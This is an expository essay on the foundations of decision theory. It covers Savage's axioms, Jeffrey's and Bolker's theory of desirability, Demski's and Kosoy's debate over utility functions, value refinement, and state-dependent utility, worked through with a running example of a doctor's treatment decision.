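Under P2, anyone who prefers A to B must also prefer C to D, because the offers in each pair differ only if it rains, and in the rain both pairs pose the same choice between the museum and the cinema. The Allais choices violate P2 if the outcomes are amounts of money. P2 also lets us define what it means to prefer one act to another "given" an event. To find out which of two acts someone prefers given rain, we alter both so that they have the same outcome if it stays dry, and see which the person prefers. Under P2, the answer doesn't depend on which shared outcome we use.

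Savage introduces the principle with the example of a businessman considering buying a property before an election. He would buy if he knew that the Republican would win, and also if he knew that the Democrat would win, so he decides to buy. Pawitan and Lee object that this illustrates dominance and not P2, since the businessman compares two acts while P2 concerns four. But his reasoning does follow from P1 and P2 if we add another act, buying only if the Republican wins. Buying outright differs from this conditional purchase only if the Democrat wins, and in that case he prefers to buy, so he ranks buying outright higher. The conditional purchase differs from not buying only if the Republican wins, and in that case he also prefers to buy, so he ranks the conditional purchase above not buying. By transitivity, he prefers buying outright to not buying. This proof requires him to be able to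 rank the conditional purchase, even though the seller may not have offered it.

P3 requires the agent to rank outcomes in the same order whatever event occurs. For Savage, one outcome is better than another if the agent prefers the constant act that yields the first in every state to the constant act that yields the second in every state. He tests P3 on someone who, before a picnic, can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racket, but not both. If owning these things were the outcomes, P3 would fail, because the suit is better if the picnic is near water and the racket may be better if it isn't. Savage answers that buying them is an act, and that the outcomes are experiences such as a refreshing swim with friends or sitting on a beach with a new racket while the friends swim. P3 is therefore another reason to include in each outcome everything that matters to the agent. P3 does not apply to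 null events, given which the agent is indifferent among all acts. Savage takes these to be the events that the agent considers virtually impossible.

P4 is about bets. Suppose someone has a brown egg and a white egg, and we offer them a dollar if the egg they pick turns out to be good. We also promise to exchange both eggs for good ones whatever happens, so that wanting good eggs to eat cannot affect the choice. If they pick the brown egg, Savage concludes that they think it more likely to be good than the white one. P4 requires them to pick the same egg if we change the size of the prize. Someone might think harder about a dollar than about a penny, but Savage sets this aside by assuming that thinking takes no effort. P5 requires only that the agent prefer some outcome to some other, since a person indifferent to every prize would have no reason to pick either egg.

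According to P6, small enough events do not matter much. If the agent prefers one act to another, then for any outcome, however good or bad, we can divide the states into finitely many events so that inserting that outcome into either act on any one of them does not reverse the preference. Savage suggests imagining a long series of tosses of a coin of one's own choosing, in which each particular sequence of heads and tails is an event of this kind. P6 plays a role like that of continuity in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. It requires infinitely many states, so the doctor would have to subdivide her three states, for example by the results of coin tosses.

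P7 is needed for acts with infinitely many possible outcomes. Under P7, if every possible outcome of one act is at least as good as a second act, then so is the first act itself. If every possible outcome is at most as good as the second act, then so is the first act. Savage showed that P7 does not follow from P1 to P6 by constructing preferences that satisfy those six axioms but violate P7. Pawitan and Lee note that adding P7 makes P3 redundant, because P3 follows from the other six axioms.

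### From bets to probabilities

Savage first defines "more probable" using preferences between bets. Given two outcomes, one better than the other, a bet on an event E gives the better outcome if E occurs and the worse one if it does not. E is more probable than F for an agent if the agent prefers the bet on E to the bet on F with the same two outcomes. By P4, this preference is the same whichever two outcomes are used, and by P1, all events fall into a single order from least to most probable.

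P2 makes this order behave like probability. Suppose the doctor thinks E is more probable than F, and D cannot occur together with either. She must then think "E or D" is more probable than "F or D". Her bets on E and F both give the worse outcome if D occurs. If both gave the better outcome when D occurs, they would be bets on "E or D" and "F or D". The two bets would still have the same outcome as each other when D occurs, so by P2 her preference between them stays the same.

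We can turn the order into numbers by comparing events with coin tosses. Suppose the doctor regards all 1,024 possible results of ten tosses as equally probable, and we offer her bets for a small prize that has nothing to do with her patient. She would rather bet that the patient has an infection than that the coin will produce one of 204 listed sequences. But if we list 205 sequences, she would rather bet on the coin. The probability she assigns to infection must then lie between 204/1,024 and 205/1,024, or about 0.199 and 0.200. With twenty tosses, the same method gives an interval less than a millionth wide. As the number of tosses grows, the interval shrinks to a single number.

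Savage proves from his axioms that the states can be divided into any number of equally probable events, without assuming that the agent believes in a fair coin. He thinks P6 is easier to accept than a direct assumption that such divisions exist. But P6 rules out a distinction that some theorists wanted to keep. The mathematician B. O. Koopman held that an exact point on a bullet is more likely to strike an exact line on a wall than the bullet is to land nowhere, although both events have a numerical probability of 0. An agent who satisfies P6 cannot prefer a bet on the line to a bet on the impossible event. Savage replies that real bullets have dots rather than points and real walls have bands rather than lines, and that how to idealise them is a matter of taste.

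### From probabilities to utilities

Once every event has a probability, each act gives every outcome a probability, just as a lottery does. Savage proves that if two acts with finitely many outcomes give the same outcomes the same probabilities, the agent must be indifferent between them, even if the outcomes depend on different events. The doctor values a nine-in-ten chance of recovery equally whether it depends on a coin or on the patient's biology. Savage then shows that preferences among these lotteries meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, including independence and continuity, and adapts their proof to obtain a utility function.

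The lottery that placed "well with side effects" at 90 on the doctor's scale now becomes an act, which leaves the patient well if some event of probability 0.9 occurs and ill otherwise. The sure result she compared it with becomes a constant act. The value of any act f with finitely many outcomes is then

V(f) = Σ P(s) · U(f(s)),

where the sum runs over the states s, grouped together wherever they have the same outcome, and f(s) is the outcome of f in state s. If the probabilities of the three columns in the doctor's table are 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02, treating is again worth 88 and not treating 80. In the formula for utility over worlds, the probabilities P(w | a) depended on the action. Here P(s) is the same for every act, and the act only determines which outcome goes with each state.

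Pawitan and Lee state the full theorem as follows. An agent's preferences satisfy P1 to P7 if and only if there are a probability measure P over states and a bounded utility function U over outcomes such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. There is only one such P. The utility function is unique except for its zero and its unit, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. (The uniqueness of P depends on giving an outcome the same utility in every state. If utilities may vary with the state, many combinations of probabilities and utilities fit the same preferences.)

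Savage's P differs from standard mathematical probability in one respect. The probabilities of two mutually exclusive events add up, but those of an infinite series of such events need not. Savage knew of no argument that rational preferences require this further condition. Requiring it would also forbid an agent to regard all the positive integers as equally likely, which he says many people find natural.

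### Whether beliefs summarise choices or explain them

The doctor originally calculated her ranking of actions from her beliefs and utilities. Savage's proof goes in the opposite direction, taking preferences among acts as evidence and deriving probabilities and utilities that describe them. Dreier (1996), in *Rational Preference*, remarks that decision theory has plenty of theorems but no agreed interpretation, and people read Savage's theorem in two very different ways.

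On one reading, probabilities and utilities only summarise preferences. Saying that the doctor gives infection a probability of 0.2 means only that she ranks bets in a certain way. Savage leans towards this reading. He defines comparative probability through bets and objects strongly to settling questions of preference by introspection. He argues that someone's opinion about the eggs would have no place in a theory of decision if it affected only their answers to questions about it.

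Choices are awkward evidence of preferences, though, because each one removes the opportunity for others. Savage imagines a hot man who likes a swim best, then a shower, then a beer. If we offer him all three, he takes the swim. Offering him the other two afterwards won't show how he ranks them on their own, because he would then be choosing between a swim with a shower and a swim with a beer. The statistician W. Allen Wallis suggested to Savage that the man rank all three, after which we draw two at random and give him whichever he ranked higher. This gives him a reason to report his whole ranking honestly. But Savage thinks the theory's main use is checking one's own consistency, and for that he considers it enough to ask oneself what one would do.

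On the other reading, the doctor treats her patient because she thinks an infection is likely enough, and her preferences are evidence of this opinion as symptoms are evidence of a disease. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists regard preferences as judgments that explain choices, while many economists identify preferences with choices or dispositions to choose. That dispute is separate from the one about beliefs, since someone could accept that preferences are judgments and still hold that beliefs are nothing more than a pattern in them.

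Several cases count against treating Savage's definition as an account of what belief is. Someone could think rain more likely than snow and yet irrationally prefer to bet on snow. The philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek describe a person who is indifferent between all outcomes and so has no preferences among bets, but who could surely still think rain more likely than snow. P5 excludes this person, so the theorem still holds, but a definition of belief should apply to them too. Null events raise a similar difficulty. Pawitan and Lee describe someone who doesn't care what happens to their wealth after they die. If the outcomes concern only this wealth, every event in which they die is null for them, although they may be quite sure they will die.

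The theorem does not show that the agent's beliefs are real either, because choices can fit a formula that resembles nothing inside the agent. Chu and Halpern's *Great Expectations* replaces probabilities with a broader class of "plausibility" measures, and addition and multiplication with more general operations. It proves that every preference relation among acts, including one that violates all of Savage's axioms, can then be represented as maximising a generalised expected utility. The framework allows enough freedom to let the "expected utility" of an act be a list of its outcomes in every state, and to rank these lists however the agent ranks the acts. Each of Savage's axioms removes some of this freedom, and together they leave ordinary probabilities and utilities. But the axioms restrict only the pattern of the agent's preferences, not what produced it.

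If the agent with a huge stored policy had a table of rankings that happened to satisfy the axioms, Savage's theorem would assign it a unique probability for every event, even though it neither stores nor calculates probabilities. Someone who thinks that beliefs summarise preferences can say that the agent believes whatever its rankings imply, but someone who thinks that beliefs explain preferences will want different evidence, such as whether one piece of news alters many of the rankings through a single internal change. The theorem is useful on either view, because the doctor can work out her probabilities from simple bets and her utilities from simple lotteries, then combine them to make a decision that she found too complicated to judge directly.

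### Small worlds and impossible acts

To apply the theory, one must choose how much the states and outcomes describe. Savage considers taking a state to be the entire past, present and future of the universe, but he doubts that anyone can make this idea precise. He says it would be "utterly ridiculous" to choose one policy for the rest of one's life by considering every such state, and that even a picnic or a game of chess is too complicated to plan this way. He therefore recommends applying the theory to "small worlds", simplified descriptions that ignore most distinctions. For example, if only one egg in a dozen is brown, the state in which the brown egg is rotten covers 2,048 states of the whole dozen, because each of the other eleven eggs may be good or rotten. Savage could not give general rules for choosing a small world and thought the choice might always depend on judgment and experience.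 Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, complains that modern followers of Savage ignore this restriction and apply his theory to everything.

Making the descriptions more detailed also creates a conflict within the theory. Savage's proof requires the agent to rank every function from states to outcomes, a requirement that the philosopher John Broome calls the rectangular field assumption. The doctor has two acts, but with three states and four possible outcomes there are 4³ = 64 such functions. One makes the patient ill only if she had no infection. Another is the constant act that leaves her well without side effects in every state. The doctor can't choose either, but she can at least imagine drugs that would work this way.

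Some of the acts Savage requires are impossible to imagine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of choosing between lemonade and cocoa for the weekend. Lemonade is better in hot weather than in cold, so to satisfy P3, outcomes must specify the weather, as in "I drink lemonade in hot weather". Two drinks and two kinds of weather give four outcomes, and Savage requires the agent to rank all sixteen ways of assigning them to hot and cold weather. Only four of these are coherent. The other twelve include an act that results in drinking lemonade in hot weather if the weather is cold. All four constant acts, which Savage uses to define preference among outcomes, are among the incoherent twelve. The problem is worst when each outcome is a complete possible world, because a complete world already includes the state in which it occurs.

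Dreier argues that this is not such an important problem. One could support that conclusion by requiring only that the agent's preferences among possible acts be extendable to the impossible ones without violating the axioms, as many theorists already do for gaps in a ranking. But this weakens the theorem, because there may be several ways to extend the preferences, each with its own probabilities. If we hold the doctor's utilities and her opinion of the drug fixed, her preference for treating shows only that she gives infection a probability above one ninth. We would need many more comparisons to establish that the probability is 0.2.

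Another reply follows Savage's treatment of the picnic and describes outcomes by what the person gets from them. "A very refreshing drink" doesn't mention the weather, and someone could imagine having one on a cold day. This works well for lemonade but is less convincing for someone who cares about facts beyond their own experience, like the person who would rather write the novel than use Nozick's machine. Descriptions of that person's outcomes have to include those facts, which may be incompatible with some of the states.

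### Acts that influence the states

Savage's formula uses the same P(s) for every act, so the agent's choice must not affect how likely the states are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who enjoys smoking and is deciding whether to quit. A natural choice of states is a long life and a short one. Suppose that a long life has a utility of 100, a short one 0, and that smoking adds 5 to either. Smoking is then better in both states, so the businessman's reasoning recommends it. But suppose she thinks her chance of a long life is 50 per cent if she smokes and 80 per cent if she quits. Smoking then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 105 + 0.5 × 5 = 55 and quitting has one of 0.8 × 100 = 80, so it would be reasonable for her to quit.

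A defender of Savage can reply that the states in this problem should describe something that smoking doesn't change, such as how her body would react to it, rather than lengths of life. The states in the doctor's table already meet this condition, since whether the drug would cure an infection doesn't depend on whether the doctor prescribes it. Suitable states may exist for every decision, though they can be unnatural and hard to find.

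The harder difficulty is that someone has to choose these states before anyone can apply the theory. P2 is a reasonable demand on the smoker's preferences only if she believes that her choice doesn't affect which state is true. An observer who wants to derive all her beliefs from her preferences therefore needs to know some of them at the start.

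## Jeffrey's theory: actions as propositions with a desirability

In Savage's theory, states have probabilities, outcomes have utilities, and acts connect states to outcomes. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), uses propositions for all three. Someone can have an opinion about whether it will rain and can also want it to rain, so the same proposition has a probability and a desirability, which is a number for how good its truth would be. Actions are propositions too. "The doctor treats the patient" is true in some possible worlds and false in others, just like "it rains", and it counts as an action only because the doctor can make it true.

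### Jeffrey's equation

Most propositions can be true in more than one way. Suppose we divide p into propositions p₁, …, pₙ, so that exactly one of them is true whenever p is. The desirability of p is then

Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) · P(pᵢ | p),

the average of the desirabilities of the different ways p can be true, weighted by how likely each is if p is true.

"The doctor treats the patient" can be true when the patient has no infection, an infection that the drug cures, or an infection that the drug doesn't cure. These three cases have desirabilities of 90, 90 and −10. Weighting these by the probabilities 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02 gives treating a desirability of 88, as before. If there are finitely many worlds and each pᵢ contains just one of them, Jeffrey's equation is the same as the earlier formula for the value of an action.

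The parts can also be larger than single worlds or final outcomes. The doctor could divide treating only by whether the patient has an infection. Treating is worth 90 without an infection and 80 with one, and 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 80 is again 88. The 80 is an average over the infections that the drug cures and those it does not. Every way of dividing a proposition gives the same answer, so the doctor can stop dividing wherever she has a firm opinion. She can also work backward. If she is sure from experience that treating such patients is worth 88 overall, and 90 when they have no infection, then treating an infected patient must be worth 80. Savage has to distinguish the utility of outcomes from the expected utility of acts, whereas Jeffrey uses a single scale on which any value may be an average of others.

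Facts that the doctor cannot control also have desirabilities. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.9 probability that she will treat this patient, whether or not there is an infection. Then the desirability of "the patient has an infection" is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 0 = 72, and that of "the patient has no infection" is 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 100 = 91. Her situation as a whole is worth 0.2 × 72 + 0.8 × 91 = 87.2. We can think of desirability as the value of a piece of news. Learning that there is no infection would be good news, because 91 is more than 87.2, and learning that there is one would be bad news, because 72 is less. Learning that she treats the patient would be slightly good news, because treating has a desirability of 88.

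### Averaging, impartiality and Bolker's theorem

Like Savage, Jeffrey wants to derive these numbers from preferences, but his agent ranks propositions instead of functions from states to outcomes. The ranking must be complete, transitive and continuous, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, and must meet two further conditions.

Averaging applies to any two propositions that cannot both be true. If the agent prefers one to the other, the proposition that one or the other is true must rank strictly between them. If the agent is indifferent, it must rank level with both. For example, the doctor prefers treating an infected patient whom the drug cures to treating one whom it does not, so treating an infected patient without knowing whether the drug will work must rank between the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes averaging as a weak version of the sure-thing principle.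 Unlike that principle, it doesn't directly conflict with the Allais choices, and it is reasonable even if the agent's choice affects which state is true.

Impartiality is a condition on the agent's preferences. Suppose the agent is indifferent between two incompatible propositions, p and q, and a third proposition r is incompatible with both and differs from them in desirability. If the agent is also indifferent between "p or r" and "q or r", impartiality requires the agent to remain indifferent when r is replaced with any other proposition incompatible with p and q. Jeffrey's equation shows why. Let p and q each have a desirability of 0, and r a desirability of 100. The desirability of "p or r" is then 100 × P(r) / (P(p) + P(r)). If p and r each have a probability of 0.1, this is 50. If q has a probability of 0.3, "q or r" has a desirability of only 25, because q makes up more of the disjunction's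 probability. The agent is therefore indifferent between the two disjunctions only if p and q are equally probable, and in that case replacing r would make no difference. Impartiality plays the same role as Savage's P4, under which the size of a prize does not affect which event the agent prefers to bet on.

Jeffrey was frank about why he included impartiality: "The axiom is there because we need it". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a better defence. If r is the best of the three, a reasonable person who thought p less probable than q would prefer "p or r" to "q or r", since it gives a higher chance of r. Someone who is indifferent between them must therefore think p and q equally probable, and should stay indifferent whatever proposition replaces r. This argument is convincing to anyone who already weighs possibilities by their probabilities, but it is less useful as an independent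 reason to do so, which one might have hoped the axioms would provide.

The theorem also requires the propositions to form a complete, atomless Boolean algebra. In a Boolean algebra, combining propositions with "and", "or" and "not" always gives another proposition. The algebra is complete if even infinitely many propositions can be joined by "or", and atomless if every proposition except the impossible one can be divided into more specific ones. For example, "it rains" can be divided into "it rains and a coin lands heads" and "it rains and a coin lands tails", and further tosses can divide these again.

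The mathematician Ethan Bolker, not Jeffrey, first proved the theorem. Suppose the propositions form a complete, atomless Boolean algebra, and an agent ranks all of them except the impossible one. If the ranking is complete, transitive and continuous and satisfies averaging and impartiality, then there are a probability measure and a desirability function, related by Jeffrey's equation, such that the agent always prefers the proposition with the higher desirability. Bolker stated and interpreted this result for decision theorists in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967).

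The underlying mathematics comes from *Functions resembling quotients of measures* (Bolker, 1966), whose title describes desirability well. A measure is a quantity that adds up over separate parts, as probability does. Desirability does not add up, because joining two incompatible propositions worth 50 each with "or" gives another worth 50. But probability times desirability does add up, so desirability is the quotient of two measures, this product divided by probability.

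Bolker's theorem guarantees less uniqueness than Savage's. Several pairs of probability and desirability functions can fit the same preferences, because some transformations that mix the two functions leave the ranking unchanged. Which of two propositions is more probable can even differ between these pairs.

### What the theory gains over Savage's, and what it costs

In exchange, Jeffrey's theory does not need impossible acts. In the example of lemonade and cocoa, most of the acts that Savage required the agent to rank made no sense. In Jeffrey's theory, the two drinks and two kinds of weather give four basic possibilities. Joining these with "or" in every way gives fifteen propositions, each of which could be true. "I drink lemonade in hot weather, and it is cold" is the impossible proposition, which the agent does not have to rank.

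The states also no longer have to be independent of the agent's choice. The smoker can divide "she smokes" into smoking with a long life and smoking with a short one, and Jeffrey's equation weights the desirability of each by its probability if she smokes. Quitting then has the higher desirability, 80 to 55. She gets this sensible answer from the description of the problem that first occurred to her, without having to find a fact about her physiology that smoking doesn't change. Because the states can depend on her choice, Jeffrey's theory has no sure-thing principle, which would have favored smoking.

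The drawback is that the agent has to think about its own actions as if they were news. The doctor has opinions about how likely she is to treat the patient and how good it would be if she did, just as she might about the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to assessing one's options from a third-person perspective. This has at least one awkward consequence, although the encyclopedia suggests it may have none. Jeffrey's ranking includes only propositions with a probability above 0, since P(pᵢ | p) is otherwise undefined. A doctor who is certain that she will treat the patient therefore cannot assign any desirability to not treating, even though she is free not to treat and may want to check that she is right. The best reply is that nobody should be certain of a choice before making it. Thinking of actions as news causes more serious trouble when an action is evidence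 for something it does not cause, as in Newcomb's problem.

### Whether worlds are needed

We have been treating propositions as sets of possible worlds. But if every proposition can be divided further, no proposition is specific enough to pick out a single world, and Bolker's theorem assigns no desirability to complete worlds. The theorem uses only the relations between propositions. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* uses this to do without worlds altogether.

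*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* argues against what Demski calls "reductive utility", the view that worlds are physical configurations and that the utility function must be computable. Demski admits that he has met this view mainly in conversation and might be attacking a straw man. But he thinks it is easy to slip into, partly because an agent seems to need a utility function that it can calculate.

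One problem with defining utility over worlds is that the utility function can stop applying when the agent learns more physics. Suppose an agent wants people to be well, and its utility function takes a list of particle positions as input. If the agent becomes convinced that there are only fields and no particles, its utility function no longer applies to any world it considers possible, although it still wants people to be well. In Demski's alternative, beliefs and desirabilities attach directly to anything the agent can think about. The agent treats tables and quarks alike, because it infers both from experience. "The patient is well" can have a desirability before the agent knows any physics, and what it later learns about fields gives it new ways to divide that proposition into more specific ones.

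Demski's other example is a utility function that no program can compute. An agent may press a button on any day. It gets a utility of 10 if it ever presses the button and −10 if it never does. We can write a complete history as an endless string of digits, with a 1 for the day of the press and a 0 for every other day. To compute the utility function, a program would have to read the string and, after finitely many steps, print a number as close to the true utility as we ask for. Suppose a program reads only the first 1,000 digits of a string of zeros and prints a number within 1 of −10. It would print the same number for a string whose first 1 is the 1,001st digit, but the utility of that history is 10.

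The agent can still work out desirabilities with simple arithmetic, without inspecting an infinite history. In Demski's version, it starts with a probability of ½ that it will never press the button, ¼ that it will press it on the first day, ⅛ on the second, and so on. The desirability of its situation is then ½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0. If a day passes without a press, the probability that it will ever press the button drops to 1/3, and the desirability drops to about −3.3. After three days without a press, the probability is 1/9 and the desirability is about −7.8. Since pressing the button now is worth 10, the agent should press it.

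This fits Demski's suspicion that people have expectations about propositions but nothing much like a utility function. It also shows that Jeffrey's equation can be a consistency condition on numbers the agent already has, whatever their origin, rather than a procedure that starts from worlds.

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the theory of artificial agents, replied in a review published alongside the essay. Kosoy agrees that changing physics is a real problem, but argues that Jeffrey's framework contains only a hint of a solution. A full solution would have to specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions and how observations change their desirabilities, then prove that such an agent behaves well. Kosoy also argues that an agent can keep a utility function through a change in physics, and points to infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that does this by replacing ordinary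 expected values with a different kind. Kosoy acknowledges that the theory has drawbacks.

A simpler way to keep a utility function is to define it over something other than particle positions. The doctor's utility function depends on whether the patient is well and has side effects. If she learns new physics, she can change her beliefs about what makes patients well without changing her utilities. So the example of changing physics counts more against the first part of reductive utility, which identifies worlds with physical configurations, than against utility over worlds in general.

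In the button example, Kosoy doubts that we need uncomputable utility functions, and also shows that desirabilities can be just as hard to compute. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random, by tossing a coin for each of its digits, and the button goes down on day n if the program halts after n steps. We can work out the probability of any pattern of presses over the first ten days by running the possible programs for ten steps. But the probability that the button ever goes down is the probability that a random program eventually halts. This is Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute to arbitrary accuracy. The desirability of the whole situation depends on it, so the agent cannot compute that desirability either.

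Demski's example worked because he chose convenient beliefs. He prefers a theory that replaces exact probabilities with logical induction, in which an agent keeps revising its estimates of mathematical claims, such as whether a program halts, as it calculates further. These estimates are only meant to be hard to exploit through bets. The agent always has an estimate to act on, but that estimate can be badly wrong. Demski concedes that if waiting brought a real benefit, the agent could put off pressing the button forever while always expecting to press it eventually. Kosoy is still not convinced that logical induction solves the problem.

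Demski later said that he had conflated three separate points: that beliefs can attach directly to propositions, that utilities can too, and that uncomputable utility functions seem less strange if utilities do. The first two are well supported, since Bolker's theorem doesn't require worlds and any utility function over worlds yields desirabilities by averaging. Worlds are therefore optional, but we can still use them where they are convenient, as they are for the doctor. Her judgment about treatment depends on her beliefs about infection and the drug, whether or not she divides the possibilities down to individual worlds.

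### Refining one's values

An agent that assigns desirabilities to propositions can start with coarse propositions and divide them into finer ones as it thinks. London and Mohseni (2025) use this in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* to model an agent that is unsure of its own values. They see an advantage in Jeffrey's agents assigning probabilities to their own actions, because an agent that has only decided to "treat" may be uncertain which more specific action it will take.

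Suppose the doctor has never asked herself whether she would rather treat the patient at home or in hospital. She thinks each equally likely if she treats, and values treating at 88. She suspects that if she thought about it, she would value one at 92 and the other at 84, but she doesn't know which. The average would still be 88, so she has no reason to change the value she puts on treating. But once she has worked out which option is better, she can choose the one worth 92. She should therefore expect to gain 4 by thinking before she acts.

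London and Mohseni prove a general version of this result under two assumptions. The agent's present valuation of an action must equal the valuation it expects to have after refining it, and the agent must think the finer actions might differ in value. Refining an action that currently ranks first then has a strictly positive expected gain, provided that thinking does not itself reduce utility. If each new distinction reduces utility by a fixed amount and the expected gains shrink towards zero, the agent should keep refining as long as the next expected gain is at least that amount.

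The doctor gains only if she can choose between the finer actions. If the hospital decided where patients stay, she would learn more about her values by reflecting but would not gain the extra 4. The result is not strong evidence for Jeffrey's framework over its rivals, since London and Mohseni suspect they could prove similar theorems in Savage's framework or von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

Refinement can also help people who disagree. In London and Mohseni's example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and seem to have only two options, dividing it or fighting over it. When they think about why they want it, they find that the arborist cares mostly about the seeds and the baker about the rind, so they can divide it in a way that suits both better than an ordinary split. Similarly, a single person torn between honesty and compassion may find a way of telling the truth that is also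 the kindest thing to do, and so avoid having to weigh one value against the other. London and Mohseni prove only that this happens with positive probability, if the agent's uncertainty allows for such an option. Without one, the person still has to weigh the two values.

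## Whether choices can reveal belief apart from value

The contrast between Savage's single probability and the several that Bolker's theorem allows is smaller than it looks. Savage's probability is unique only if each outcome is given the same utility in every state, and a doctor could value an outcome differently in different states without changing any of her choices.

### Two doctors who always agree

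Imagine a second doctor who gives infection a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.2. Her utilities for infected patients are 0.4 times the first doctor's, and her utilities for healthy patients are 1.6 times the first doctor's.

| | Probability | Utility of treating | Utility of not treating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor, no infection | 0.8 | 90 | 100 |
| First doctor, infection | 0.2 | 80 | 0 |
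| Second doctor, no infection | 0.5 | 144 | 160 |
| Second doctor, infection | 0.5 | 32 | 0 |

The second doctor values treating at 0.5 × 144 + 0.5 × 32 = 88 and not treating at 0.5 × 160 + 0.5 × 0 = 80, just as the first does. The two also agree about every other act that doesn't change the probability of infection, because probability times utility in each state is the same for both. The second doctor's probability for the healthy state is lower, but her utilities there are higher by the same factor. In the infected state, her probability is higher and her utilities are lower by the same factor. Preferences therefore determine the product of probability and utility in each state, but not the probability and utility separately.

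This works for any beliefs. Suppose P and U describe someone's preferences and P gives every state a positive probability. Take any other probability measure Q that does the same, and give outcome x in state s the utility

U_s(x) = (P(s) / Q(s)) · U(x).

Q and the new utilities describe the same preferences. Such utilities are state-dependent, meaning that the same outcome can have different utilities in different states.

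Watching the doctors learn doesn't help either. Suppose a blood test gives a result that is 4/9 as likely in infected patients as in healthy ones. The first doctor lowers her probability of infection from 0.2 to 0.1 and stops treating, because treating is now worth 89 and not treating 90. The second lowers hers from 0.5 to 4/13, or about 0.31. She now values treating at about 109.5 and not treating at about 110.8, so she stops too. The test multiplies both doctors' odds of infection by the same factor, and their choices still don't reveal the difference between them.

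### The convention behind Savage's unique probability

Savage's axioms are conditions on preferences, and the two doctors have the same preferences, so they satisfy the same axioms. P3 requires the order of outcomes to be the same in every state, and both doctors prefer a well patient to an ill one whether or not there is an infection. But P3 does not require the gap between "well" and "ill" to be equally wide in both states. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, explains that Savage's probability is unique only among descriptions that keep the scale of utility constant across states. He quotes the economist Edi Karni, who calls this constancy a convention that the axioms do not imply. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* concludes that even if someone's beliefs really do take the form of a probability measure, and their choices satisfy all the axioms, no choice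 can test whether Savage's measure is the one in their head.

In 1990, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane used two currencies to illustrate the problem. Suppose someone values money in proportion to its amount and is indifferent between a dollar if the government falls and a dollar if it survives. A euro will buy one dollar if the government falls and two if it survives. An observer who assumes that a dollar has the same utility in both cases will conclude that the person gives each a probability of 1/2. A second observer assumes instead that a euro has the same utility in both cases. Because the person would rather have a euro if the government survives, when it buys more, this observer will conclude that the person gives survival a probability of 2/3. Both observers can apply Savage's theorem correctly and still attribute different beliefs to the same person, because they assume constant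 utility for different currencies.

Ramsey tried to avoid the problem by starting from an "ethically neutral" proposition, one whose truth or falsity the agent doesn't care about in itself. If the agent is also indifferent between betting on it and betting against it, the proposition gets a probability of 1/2. Some of Ramsey's followers define neutrality by the bets alone. That definition fails because the government's survival counts as neutral when the bets are in dollars but not when they are in euros. Baccelli thinks Ramsey's own version doesn't solve the problem either, because it works only if we have already ruled out utilities that vary with the state.

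The convention is often sensible. The earlier coin-toss method measured the doctor's belief with a small prize unrelated to her patient, and most people would expect her to value such a prize equally in both states. But this is a judgment about her values, and we have to make it before we can measure her beliefs.

### Evidence that could tell the doctors apart

One approach is to look for a prize whose value doesn't depend on the state. Money is a poor candidate. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, David Matolcsi considers measuring someone's belief in future hyperinflation by offering them a choice between a dollar if it doesn't happen and ten dollars if it does. Someone who thinks hyperinflation quite likely might still choose the first offer, because ten dollars would buy almost nothing after hyperinflation.

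An investor's bets on a market crash also fail to separate her beliefs from how much she values money. Suppose she gives a crash a probability of 0.1, and a dollar is worth three times as much to her after a crash as it is otherwise. She will bet as if the probability were 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9) = 0.25. Traders who price derivatives routinely use such numbers and rarely need to separate them into belief and value, because the product of the two is enough to predict what she will pay.

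Matolcsi's own suggestion is a happy planet that appears far away, where nothing on Earth can affect it. If you are indifferent between getting the planet in the event of hyperinflation and getting it with a 10 per cent chance, decided by a random number generator, then your probability of hyperinflation is 10 per cent. He admits that this stops working for some questions, such as how many alien civilisations exist, because one more happy planet may be worth less in a universe already full of them. Nobody can create planets for a real experiment either, so in practice the method relies on asking people what they would prefer.

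According to Baccelli, the statistician Robert Nau draws the general conclusion that we must accept probability as a basic notion and learn about it from what people say. We do this without hesitation in ordinary life. If we ask the two doctors how common infections are, one will say 20 per cent and the other 50. Only someone who insists on using choices alone has to reject their answers as evidence.

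The economist Jacques Drèze found that choices can distinguish the doctors after all if they can influence the state. Suppose that each could have vaccinated the patient a week earlier, and both believe that this would have halved the probability of infection. Vaccination also gives the patient a sore arm, which the first doctor counts as a loss of 5. Her best plan after vaccination would be not to treat, with a value of 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × (−5) = 85. This is less than the 88 she expects without vaccination, so she doesn't vaccinate. The second doctor counts a sore arm as a loss of 2 in an infected patient and 8 in a healthy one. Her best plan after vaccination is worth 0.75 × 152 + 0.25 × (−2) = 113.5, so she vaccinates.

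No other belief about the vaccine would bring the second doctor back into line with the first. To keep all the products the same after vaccination, she would have to give infection a probability of 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25 and no infection a probability of 0.9 / 1.6 = 0.5625, but these add up to 0.8125 instead of 1. A test result changed both doctors' probabilities without exposing the difference because they could rescale the probabilities afterwards. With the vaccine, they compare vaccinating with not vaccinating, so the values of the two acts have to be on one scale.

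Baccelli proves a general version. If the agent's acts produce as many linearly independent probability distributions over the states as there are states, then no rescaling of the utilities fits the same choices. The proof assumes that influencing the states takes the same effort whichever act the agent chooses. It also assumes that the scale of utility in a state doesn't depend on the act chosen. This second assumption is weaker than Savage's convention, but choices can't confirm either one.

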